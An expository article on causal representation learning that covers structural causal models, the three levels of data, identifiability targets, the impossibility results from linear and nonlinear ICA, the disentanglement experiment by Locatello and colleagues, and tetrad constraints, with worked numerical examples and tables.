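# Recovering latent causal variables from observational, interventional and counterfactual data

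## The recovery problem and the three kinds of data

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that tries to recover a small number of unobserved variables, and the causal relations among them, from the high-dimensional data they generated, such as photographs or the activity of thousands of genes. Factor analysis and independent component analysis contributed the idea that a few hidden factors can account for many measurements. The formal study of causation contributed a way to describe what happens when someone changes one of those factors. Much of the field's output consists of theorems about when this kind of recovery is possible.

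Researchers look for latent variables because causes often do not act at the level of what is measured. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that intervening on a single pixel is rarely meaningful, while rotating the object in the picture is. Genes likewise act in coordinated groups, and a biologist may learn more by treating a group as one causal variable.

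A light tunnel is a concrete example. It is a box with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two polarizers on motorised frames in between. The polarizers are filters whose relative angle determines how much light passes. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe in *The Causal Chambers* how they built the tunnel as a test bench with well-understood physics. Five settings determine the picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles of the two polarizers. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) drew these settings at random, using a linear rule with Gaussian noise that made some settings depend on others. They took 10,000 pictures this way, then five more sets of 10,000, each with a single setting shifted.

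The recovery problem is how much someone could work out about the settings, and about which setting influences which, from the pictures alone. The pictures do contain the information. When Gamella and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 pictures with the true settings as labels, it predicted the settings of unseen pictures with an R² of 0.976, where 1 is perfect. Even the two angles, which affect the brightness only through their difference, leave separate traces because reflections off the frames form a halo at the edge of the image.

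Without labels, nothing in a photograph marks "amount of red" as a more natural coordinate than "red plus half the blue". No number of photographs can show that the experimenters measured red on a scale from 0 to 255, or that they listed it first. The recovery problem is to find out which properties of the hidden variables and their graph the data distribution determines, and which stay arbitrary however much data one collects.

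The tunnel's optics are real, but the experimenters programmed the causal relations among its settings. Its data can therefore be used to test assumptions about how hidden variables produce images, but not whether causal models of this type describe nature.

### The model behind the data

Most of the theory shares a template, which von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, state in a general form. There are $n$ latent causal variables $V_1, \dots, V_n$. A structural causal model (SCM) sets each of them by an equation

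$$V_i := g_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, U_i),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ are the direct causes of $V_i$, its parents, and $U_i$ is a noise term of its own. The noise terms are independent of one another, which excludes any further hidden cause acting on two latent variables at once. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph $G$, which may not contain a cycle. Substituting the equations into one another turns the whole system into a single map from noise to variables, $V = g(U)$.

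The analyst sees only $X = f(V)$. The mixing function $f$ is unknown and the same for every observation. In the tunnel, it comprises the lamp, the filters and the camera. Researchers usually assume that $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse on the set of possible observations, so two different settings never give the same picture. Most of the theory also takes $n$ as known and $f$ as free of noise. The real tunnel does have noise, because the LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second and the camera sensor adds errors.

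Because the noise terms are independent, the joint density of the latent variables splits into one factor per variable:

$$p(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}).$$

Each factor is a mechanism. The chain rule of probability allows a product of conditional densities in any order of the variables, but the causal order is distinctive because its factors can change one at a time. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the textbook case of altitude and temperature. Two regions may have very different distributions of altitude, yet the temperature to expect at a given altitude is nearly the same in both. This stability disappears if one factorises the other way, into temperature and altitude given temperature.

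A two-variable example is small enough to check by hand:

$$V_1 = U_1, \qquad V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2,$$

with $U_1$ and $U_2$ independent and standard normal. The mixing function is the identity, so $X_1 = V_1$ and $X_2 = V_2$. The analyst does not know this and has to allow for any invertible $f$. The data have mean zero and covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the 5 is $2^2 \cdot 1 + 1$. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero has no other parameters, so even an infinite sample yields only the numbers 1, 2 and 5. Many models fit them, including one that puts the noise terms in the place of the causal variables and has no arrow at all (the spurious ICA solution).

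Even if the analyst knew $f$ and so observed $V_1$ and $V_2$ directly, the direction of the arrow would still be unknown. Drawing $V_2$ from a normal distribution with variance 5 and setting $V_1$ to $0.4\,V_2$ plus noise of variance 0.2 gives the same covariance matrix. The graphs $V_1 \to V_2$ and $V_2 \to V_1$ are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences (here, none). With three variables, the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$, its reversal, and the fork $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \to V_3$ all imply only that $V_1$ and $V_3$ are independent given $V_2$. The graph $V_1 \to V_2 \leftarrow V_3$ is not equivalent to them, because it implies that $V_1$ and $V_3$ are independent, but not that they are independent given $V_2$.

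Inferring a graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if we add $V_3 = V_2 - 2V_1 + U_3$ to the example. $V_1$ is a direct cause of $V_3$, but its direct influence cancels its influence through $V_2$, leaving $V_3 = U_2 + U_3$, which is independent of $V_1$. von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such a cancellation has probability zero for randomly chosen coefficients. This argument is weaker for regulated systems, because their controllers are designed to cancel influences. For example, the wind tunnel that Gamella and colleagues built alongside the light tunnel has a mode in which a computer keeps adjusting the fans to hold the pressure constant.

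An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. It is perfect if the new mechanism no longer depends on the parents, so that $p_i(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$ becomes some $\tilde p_i(v_i)$. Fixing $V_i$ at a constant is the extreme case, but drawing it from a new distribution also counts. A soft intervention changes the mechanism and may keep the dependence on the parents. Komanduri and colleagues reserve "imperfect" for soft interventions that keep all the original parents, while other authors use "soft" and "imperfect" interchangeably. In the example, replacing $V_2$ with a fresh standard normal draw is a perfect intervention, and the covariance matrix becomes the identity. Changing the coefficient from 2 to 1 is a soft intervention, and the variances of $V_1$ and $V_2$ become 1 and 2, with covariance 1.

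A single-node intervention changes one mechanism, while a multi-node intervention changes several together, as when a drug acts on more than one process in a cell. The analyst may know that an experiment changed something but not which latent variable it targeted. The review in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) stresses that most of the theory does not require knowing the targets or the graph.

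### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what we can infer from one observation about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Questions of intervention concern the effect of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will cure my headache. Counterfactual questions concern a particular case in the past, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Researchers on causal representations have also used these levels to classify data.

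Observational data are a single dataset of independent draws from one distribution, like the 10,000 tunnel pictures with no setting shifted. Interventional data are several such datasets, or environments, which share the mixing function and differ through interventions on one underlying SCM. If environment $e$ changes the mechanisms in the set $\mathcal{I}^e$, its latent density is

$$p^e(v) = \prod_{i \in \mathcal{I}^e} p_i^e(v_i \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) \prod_{j \notin \mathcal{I}^e} p_j(v_j \mid v_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}).$$

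The datasets are unpaired, meaning a picture in one environment is not matched to a picture in another. The analyst can therefore compare distributions across environments but not individual cases.

Counterfactual data consist of matched pairs, each showing one case before and after an intervention, with every noise term held fixed except at the target. In the example, the case $U_1 = 1$, $U_2 = -1$ gives $V = (1, 1)$. If an intervention sets $V_1$ to 3, $V_2$ becomes 5 because $U_2$ is still $-1$, and the pair is $(1,1)$ and $(3,5)$. From this pair, someone who could see the latent variables would learn that raising $V_1$ by 2 raised $V_2$ by exactly 4. An interventional dataset with $V_1$ set to 3 contains values of $V_2$ scattered around 6 with variance 1, and none of them comes from the case that started at $(1,1)$.

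Matched pairs are hard to get outside simulators and controlled devices. The tunnel's computer could in principle replay the same random numbers with one setting changed, but in medicine nobody can rerun a trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. For images, a common substitute is augmentation, where researchers rotate or recolour a photograph and treat the two versions as a pair.

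The word "paired" can be confusing because it sometimes describes datasets rather than individual observations. One theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues uses pairs of environments. Each pair consists of two datasets that the analyst knows come from different interventions on the same variable, as when a laboratory runs the same set-up with two parameter values. Individual observations are not matched across the two datasets, so the data are interventional.

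The level of the training data need not match the level of the questions later put to the model. A model trained on matched pairs may be used only to sort pictures by colour, which is a question of association. Conversely, observational data can sometimes answer a question about an intervention. In an example of Pearl's, a variable $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, $X$ affects $Y$, and all three are observable. The effect of setting $X$ is then $\sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)P(z)$, which needs only observational data. The assumed graph supplies the information missing from the data. These data cannot confirm or refute the graph, because it has no missing arrows and therefore implies no independence to check.

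Komanduri and colleagues give the standard recipe for answering counterfactual questions. One infers the noise terms from the observed case, changes the SCM, and recomputes the variables with the same noise, which is how the pair $(1,1)$ and $(3,5)$ arose. The recipe requires the equations, which even a perfect fit to interventional data can leave undetermined. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that gaps between the levels are the normal case.

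### What counts as recovery

A model may reproduce the distribution of the data exactly and still have the wrong latent variables. Moran and Aragam separate these two achievements as generation and understanding, and attribute the success of generative AI to the first. Identifiability is the property that closes the gap. Von Kügelgen's thesis, *Identifiable Causal Representation Learning*, frames it as a question about infinite data: when are two representations that satisfy the same learning objective guaranteed to be equivalent? Formally, write $\theta$ for everything the analyst does not know (mixing function, graph, mechanisms) and $\sim$ for a tolerated ambiguity. The model is identifiable up to $\sim$ if

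$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\tilde\theta}(x) \ \text{for all } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \theta \sim \tilde\theta.$$

The definition does not specify how to find $\theta$ or how many observations that would take. Its strength depends on the choice of $\sim$, and researchers have proved theorems for several choices.

The strongest target in general use is componentwise recovery, in which each learned variable $Z_j$ is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, $Z_j = \psi_j(V_{\pi(j)})$ for some relabelling $\pi$, and the learned graph matches the true one under the same relabelling. In the example, returning $(-5V_2,\ V_1^3)$ with an arrow from the second entry to the first would be a full success. Interventional data without parametric restrictions cannot support a stronger result, because von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for every intervention on the true variables, there is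 one on the relabelled and rescaled variables that targets the same number of variables and produces the same observations. Under stricter assumptions, each $\psi_j$ can be narrowed to multiplication by a constant. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* calls this scale-permutation-identifiability.

Recovery up to an affine map allows $Z = AV + b$ for any invertible matrix $A$. This removes the nonlinear part of the mixing, but it allows $V_1 + V_2$ and $V_1 - V_2$ as well as $V_1$ and $V_2$, so no single coordinate can be interpreted causally. Affine recovery is mainly useful as a step in a proof. Komanduri and colleagues observe that authors typically establish linear recovery before using independence or sparsity to separate the variables.

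With mixing among parents, $Z_j$ may depend on $V_j$ and its direct causes. In the example, $Z_1$ must then be a function of $V_1$ alone, since $V_1$ has no parents, while $Z_2$ could be $V_2 - 2V_1$, which is the noise term $U_2$. This guarantee is weaker than componentwise recovery. It neither implies nor is implied by affine recovery, which restricts the form of the mixing but not which variables are mixed.

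Block recovery identifies a group of variables only as a whole, so the learned block is an invertible function of the true block but the variables within it may remain mixed. For the tunnel, this could mean three numbers that jointly determine the colour of the lamp, none of which is the red setting. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call block recovery weaker but often more realistic. Its usefulness depends on the size of the blocks. If both variables of the example fall into one block, any invertible function of $X$ qualifies and the analyst has learned nothing.

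An analyst may also settle for recovering only the graph. Moran and Aragam treat identifying the latent variables and identifying the graph as distinct problems, and solving one does not solve the other. The best outcome is the exact graph up to relabelling. Recovery up to transitive closure shows which variables are upstream of which but does not separate direct from indirect influence, so the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ looks the same as that chain with an extra arrow from $V_1$ to $V_3$. Recovery up to Markov equivalence distinguishes those two graphs but can leave some arrows without a direction. In the two-variable example, the transitive closure shows that $V_1$ causes $V_2$, whereas the Markov equivalence class leaves the direction undetermined.

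Experimenters mostly report two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between learned and true variables, matched to make this average as large as possible. The structural Hamming distance is the number of entries that differ between the learned and true adjacency matrices, so a missing arrow counts as one error and a reversed arrow as two.

Neither score reliably measures whether a learner has reached the targets. A learner that returns $U_1$ and $U_2$ instead of $V_1$ and $V_2$, with no arrow between them, gets an MCC of 0.72 and a distance of only 1. But a learner that returns the cube of $V_1$, which componentwise recovery permits, gets a correlation of 0.77 for that variable.

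von Kügelgen and colleagues arrange the known results by the causal level of the data, then by the assumptions on the latent model and the mixing function, and Komanduri and colleagues organise their survey in a similar way. The convention has critics, who hold that what stays invariant across datasets matters more than the level. It also leaves some data without an obvious place: *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists temporal structure, distribution shifts and multiple views of one scene among the other signals in use. The table keeps to the three levels, and each row assumes an invertible mixing function and independent noise terms.

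| Data | Further conditions | What the analyst can recover |
|---|---|---|
| One i.i.d. dataset | None | None of the targets |
| One i.i.d. dataset | Linear, non-Gaussian model; each latent variable has two children of its own | Number of latent variables and the graph |
| One i.i.d. dataset | Discrete latent variables with sufficiently distinct sets of observed children | Distribution of the latent variables; graph up to Markov equivalence |
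| Unpaired datasets: observational, plus one soft intervention per variable | Linear mixing and linear mechanisms | Graph up to transitive closure |
| Unpaired datasets: observational, plus one perfect intervention per variable | Linear mixing, or linear Gaussian mechanisms | Componentwise recovery and the graph |
| Unpaired datasets: two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | No parametric restriction | Componentwise recovery and the graph |
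| Matched pairs, soft interventions on some variables | No parametric restriction | The block of variables not downstream of the intervention |
| Matched pairs, perfect interventions on each variable in turn | No parametric restriction | Componentwise recovery and the graph |

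## Why observational data alone do not suffice (1999–2019)

An analyst cannot reach any of the recovery targets from a single dataset of independent draws without further assumptions. The proofs come from independent component analysis (ICA), an older problem in which the hidden variables do not influence one another. ICA is the special case of the causal problem in which the graph has no arrows, so a method that works when the graph is unknown must also solve ICA.

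### Linear mixing and the Gaussian exception

In linear ICA the observation is $X = AS$, where the sources $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are independent and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. For example, several microphones at a party each record a different mixture of the same voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, posed this task as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. No method can recover the order or scale of the sources, because $X$ stays the same if we reorder the sources along with the columns of $A$, or halve a source and double its column. Comon proved that these are the only ambiguities as long as at most one source is Gaussian.

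Two uniform sources show why the shape of the distribution matters. Their joint values fill a square, which linear mixing distorts into a parallelogram. Rescaling the data until the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one turns the parallelogram back into a square, though probably a tilted one, and its sides give the directions of the sources. Two Gaussian sources instead form a round cloud, which has no sides to reveal those directions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) offers another intuition. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian direction in the data points to a single source.

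The proof compares two models that produce the same data. Let $S$ and $S'$ be their sources, so that $S = BS'$ for some invertible matrix $B$. Because the components of $S'$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, and its mixed second derivatives are zero. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, rewrite this condition in terms of the densities $p_k$ of the components of $S$. For two sources it becomes

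$$B_{11}B_{12}\,(\log p_1)''(s_1) + B_{21}B_{22}\,(\log p_2)''(s_2) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s_1, s_2.$$

Changing $s_1$ alone does not change the second term, so the first term must be constant. Either $B_{11}B_{12} = 0$, or $(\log p_1)''$ is constant, which is true only of Gaussian densities. If neither source is Gaussian, each row of $B$ has a single nonzero entry, and $S'$ consists of the same sources, relabelled and rescaled. If only $S_1$ is Gaussian, the same argument applied to the second term gives $B_{21}B_{22} = 0$. The first term must then be zero, so $B_{11}B_{12} = 0$ as well. If both sources are Gaussian with variance one, both second derivatives equal $-1$ and the condition reduces to $B_{11}B_{12} + B_{21}B_{22} = 0$, which every rotation satisfies.

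The two-variable example from the previous section falls under this exception. Its covariance matrix supplies three numbers, 1, 2 and 5, and $A$ has four entries. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

both reproduce the three numbers when applied to independent standard normal sources. They differ by a rotation of 45 degrees, and every other angle gives a further solution.

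The exception matters because much of deep learning starts from Gaussian latent variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that learn to compress pictures into a few latent variables and reconstruct the pictures from them, typically assume independent Gaussian latent variables, as do generative adversarial networks. *DSReg* (2026) describes the same rotation as the obstacle for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict representations instead of pixels, when those representations have a Gaussian distribution. A training objective that depends only on the distribution of a representation cannot detect the rotation.

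### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

Non-Gaussian sources do not make the nonlinear case identifiable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, infinitely many solutions always exist, and they differ by more than order and scale. They published the full results in a journal article in 1999. Part of the argument generalises a construction by the statistician Georges Darmois from the early 1950s, which turns any two continuous variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, however dependent, into independent ones.

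The construction begins by replacing $X_1$ with its rank in the population, the share of cases that have a smaller value:

$$Y_1 = F_1(X_1), \qquad F_1(x_1) = P(X_1 \le x_1).$$

Whatever the distribution of $X_1$, the new variable $Y_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the cases lie in the lowest tenth, and so on. Next, it ranks $X_2$ only among the cases that have the same value of $X_1$:

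$$Y_2 = F_{2|1}(X_2 \mid X_1), \qquad F_{2|1}(x_2 \mid x_1) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Within each of these groups, $Y_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, for the same reason as before. Because its distribution is the same in every group, $Y_2$ is independent of $X_1$, and hence of $Y_1$. With more variables, one ranks each variable's value among the cases that share the values of all the earlier variables. The map from $X$ to $Y$ is invertible, so its inverse is a mixing function that turns independent uniform sources into exactly the observed data.

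In the example, $X_1$ is standard normal, and $X_2$ given $X_1 = x_1$ is normal with mean $2x_1$ and variance 1. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the construction gives $Y_1 = \Phi(X_1)$ and $Y_2 = \Phi(X_2 - 2X_1)$. The observation $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.84, 0.16)$. Inverting $\Phi$ in each coordinate gives $(1, -1)$, the values of the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ for that observation. Starting from $X_2$ instead, the construction gives $\Phi(X_2/\sqrt{5})$ and $\Phi((X_1 - 0.4X_2)/\sqrt{0.2})$. The same observation becomes $(0.67, 0.91)$, or $(0.45, 1.34)$ after inverting $\Phi$. Both orders give independent variables, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

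Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the order of the variables is arbitrary. The starting point is arbitrary too. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that one can replace $X_1$ with almost any function of both variables before ranking, and that function then passes for an independent component. In the light tunnel, an analyst could choose "red plus half the blue" as the first component and compute four more that are independent of it and of one another. The five would account for the distribution of the pictures perfectly. Requiring non-Gaussian sources would not help, because the analyst can stretch each component to give it any distribution. Gresele and colleagues also point out that the construction produces independent components even when the variables that generated the data depended on one another.

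### Maps that scramble the sources and leave no trace

Another proof of the impossibility transforms the true sources $S$ with a measure-preserving map, a map $h$ for which $h(S)$ has the same distribution as $S$. If $f$ is the true mixing function, then applying $f \circ h^{-1}$ to $h(S)$ gives the same observations as applying $f$ to $S$. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) points out that composing any solution of nonlinear ICA with such a map yields another solution. Constant rotations of Gaussian sources are linear examples of these maps, but there are far more nonlinear ones.

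Rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends only on its distance $r$ from the origin does not change the joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables. The points at each distance are spread evenly around a circle, and turning the whole circle keeps them evenly spread at that distance. But the rotation does change the variables, and it can bend a straight axis into a spiral. If the angle is $r$ radians, the points $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, which differ only in the first variable, move to $(0.54, 0.84)$, $(-0.83, 1.82)$ and $(-2.97, 0.42)$, which differ in both.

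Buchholz and colleagues, who credit the idea to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, state it for sources that are uniform on a cube. They rotate points inside a ball within the cube, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the ball's surface. Knowing $f$ exactly near the cube's boundary, for instance from labelled pictures with extreme settings, would not identify it. The rotation changes nothing there, so uncountably many mixing functions would still agree with everything the analyst knows and observes.

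### Why causal variables are harder still

At least four kinds of model fit the example's covariance matrix, but they predict different effects of an intervention. The averages in the table follow directly from each model's equations.

| Latent variables | Mixing | Average $X$ with the first latent variable held at 3 | Average $X$ with the second held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1 \to V_2$, with $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$ | $X_1 = V_1,\ X_2 = V_2$ | (3, 6) | (0, 3) |
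| $V_2 \to V_1$, with $V_2$ of variance 5 and $V_1 = 0.4V_2$ plus noise of variance 0.2 | $X_1 = V_1,\ X_2 = V_2$ | (3, 0) | (1.2, 3) |
| $U_1, U_2$ independent | $X_1 = U_1,\ X_2 = 2U_1 + U_2$ | (3, 6) | (0, 3) |
| $S_1, S_2$ independent | $X_1 = (S_1 + S_2)/\sqrt2,\ X_2 = (S_1 + 3S_2)/\sqrt2$ | (2.1, 2.1) | (2.1, 6.4) |

The model with $U_1$ and $U_2$ is the spurious ICA solution, and it gives the same averages as the true model. The two models differ only in the spread. Holding $V_2$ at 3 makes every $X_2$ equal to 3, while holding $U_2$ at 3 leaves $X_2$ with a variance of 4. von Kügelgen and colleagues show that every structural causal model has an alternative of this kind. Since $V = g(U)$, we can write $X = f(g(U))$, so a model with mixing function $f \circ g$, independent latent variables and no arrows between them fits the observational data perfectly.

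Non-Gaussian noise would settle the ICA problem in the linear case, but the causal problem would remain. Suppose $U_1$ and $U_2$ in the example were uniform. Linear ICA would recover them, together with the matrix whose rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. The 2 in that matrix combines the effect of $V_1$ on $V_2$ with whatever the mixing function adds, and nothing in the data tells the analyst how to divide it. For every number $b$, the model

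$$V_2 = bV_1 + U_2, \qquad X_1 = V_1, \qquad X_2 = (2-b)V_1 + V_2$$

produces the same observations. The true model has $b = 2$, the spurious ICA solution has $b = 0$, and with $b = -1$ raising $V_1$ would lower $V_2$. Methods that exploit non-Gaussian noise avoid this trap by assuming that the analyst sees the causal variables directly or by restricting the mixing.

With unrestricted nonlinear mixing, the analyst cannot learn even the composition $f \circ g$, let alone the graph. The Darmois construction maps the data to independent uniform variables, and running it in reverse maps uniform variables to any other continuous distribution on the same number of variables, including one that comes from a different causal model. Any graph on $n$ variables can therefore account for any such dataset. Gresele and colleagues note that, for i.i.d. data, no fixed distribution over the latent variables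 is enough for identifiability, whether or not it makes them independent.

Even if the latent variables were observed, independence tests would identify the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, as *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) notes. For three variables with an edge between every pair, that leaves six possible graphs, one for each causal order. An analyst who has only images faces this ambiguity as well as the one about coordinates.

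### The experiment with 12,000 models

Despite the 1999 result, machine-learning researchers proposed many methods for learning "disentangled" representations without labels. In such a representation, each coordinate responds to a single factor of variation, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) presents an impossibility theorem for this goal and a large test of the methods.

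The theorem concerns independent variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_d$ with a density, where $d > 1$. Locatello and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many invertible maps $h$ such that $h(Z)$ has the same distribution as $Z$, while every output depends on every input: $\partial h_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for all $i$ and $j$. They build each map from five steps,

$$h = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F.$$

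Here $F$ ranks each variable separately, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns the ranks into standard normal values. The orthogonal matrix $A$, which has no zero entries, mixes these values without changing their distribution. $\Phi$ and $F^{-1}$ then undo the first two steps. The maps extend the Gaussian exception to every distribution with independent components, even those without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform.

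Two uniform variables give an example that can be worked out by hand. The ranking step leaves them unchanged, and $A$ can have rows $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The point $(0.5, 0.9)$ has normal values $(0, 1.28)$, which $A$ sends to $(-0.77, -1.03)$, giving the new point $(0.22, 0.15)$. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ stays where it is, so changing only the second variable has altered both new variables. A representation that matches $Z$ coordinate by coordinate is therefore fully entangled with $h(Z)$, and the observations cannot be used to tell which of the two generated them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that this follows the earlier work on nonlinear ICA and regard the complete entanglement as the new part. Their theorem covers only independent latent variables. They expected a similar result for dependent ones, and the remark by Gresele and colleagues about priors amounts to that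 result.

The experiment compared six methods, all VAEs with an added term that pushes the latent variables towards independence or limits how much information they carry. Each method was run at six strengths of the added term, with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets with known true factors. These 12,600 runs would take an estimated two and a half years on one graphics processor. All models shared the same network design and had ten latent dimensions. Six published scores measured how well each model had separated the true factors.

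The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Because of the seed, a run with a poor strength often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no way to tell good runs from bad without the true factors, which makes the variation between runs a bigger problem. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. They also tried choosing the method and strength on a dataset with known factors and reusing that choice elsewhere. On the same dataset and the same score, with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3%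 on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, on a different dataset and a different score. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

The experiment does not directly demonstrate the theorem, which is about infinite data and models that fit perfectly. Some of the bad seeds may just reflect a poor fit. Locatello and colleagues also fixed the six strengths in advance and concede that particular methods might have done better with others. Still, the datasets were simple, and independent factors are easier to recover than causally related ones.

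### What the theorems do not exclude

The theorems describe the set of models that fit the data, but a particular learner may still pick the right one. Locatello and colleagues stress that this can happen in practice when the learner's inductive biases match the structure of the data. As an example of such biases, Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which training pushed VAEs towards mixing functions whose partial derivatives with respect to different latent variables are orthogonal, and they add that VAEs often find meaningful factors. But the analyst cannot confirm that a learner has succeeded without information from outside the dataset.

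A model can also learn everything that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, including the distribution of the observations and, under mild conditions, the surface on which they lie. An invertible scrambled representation still contains all the information about the true variables, so someone with labels could train a predictor on it to recover the tunnel's settings. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a simple analogue in which a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. However many tosses there are, they determine only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, not $\mu$ or $\sigma$ individually.

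All the counterexamples assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. If the data form a time series, or each observation is labeled with the condition it came from, the recovered components have to be independent across time lags or within every condition, which rules out many scrambled solutions.

The theorems also allow any smooth invertible mixing function. Restricting this class can rule out the rival solutions, as linear mixing does for non-Gaussian sources, but not every restriction does. Buchholz and colleagues prove that recovery still fails for volume-preserving mixing functions, even when the analyst knows the source distribution. They compare this to the mechanics of materials, where a rigid solid can only rotate and shift but an incompressible fluid can flow in endlessly many ways. Some of these flows correspond to maps that mix the sources without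 changing their distribution.

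## Extra assumptions that make observational data enough (2006–2026)

An analyst with a single dataset can recover the latent variables, their graph or both by adding assumptions that rule out the rival models. These assumptions restrict which measurements each latent variable affects, the distribution of the latent variables, or the form of the mixing function. Most of the positive results use the first kind of assumption, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in the 1920s. It suits questionnaires and exams, whose authors often write each item to measure one or two traits.

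### Measurements that depend on a single latent variable

Suppose four test scores measure one latent variable $V$ with variance 1,

$$X_i = \lambda_i V + e_i, \qquad (\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3, \lambda_4) = (1, 2, 3, 4),$$

where each score has its own independent noise term $e_i$. Nobody sees $V$, but the covariance of any two scores is the product of their loadings, the coefficients $\lambda_i$. There are three ways to split the four scores into two pairs. Multiplying the two covariances in each split gives

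$$2 \cdot 12 = 3 \cdot 8 = 4 \cdot 6 = 24.$$

These equalities are the tetrad constraints, and they hold for any loadings because each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Now suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure one latent variable, $X_3$ and $X_4$ measure another, and the two latent variables have a correlation of 0.5. The covariances across the groups halve, and the products become 24, 6 and 6. The unequal products show that one latent variable is not enough and which scores belong together.

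*Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2020) credits Silva and colleagues (2006) with using these constraints to find latent variables in linear Gaussian models. The method needs at least three pure children per latent variable, meaning measurements that depend on that variable alone and do not influence one another. With only two, different models can satisfy the same constraints. The one equality and one exception in the pattern 24, 6, 6 would also appear if all four scores measured a single latent variable and $X_1$ directly affected $X_2$. Even with enough pure children, covariances do not determine which latent variable causes the other.

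Moran and Aragam describe the same idea in factor analysis, where a pure child is called an anchor feature. If every factor has at least two anchors, any rotation of the factors destroys the pattern of zeros in the loadings, which removes the rotation ambiguity of Gaussian factors. Suppose that each variable in the running example, $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, has two anchors with loading 1. The covariance is 1 between the anchors of $V_1$, 5 between those of $V_2$, and 2 between an anchor of $V_1$ and an anchor of $V_2$. These values give the covariance matrix of the latent variables, but not the direction of the arrow between them. The exact values of $V_1$ and $V_2$ in an individual case also remain unknown, because each measurement has its own noise.

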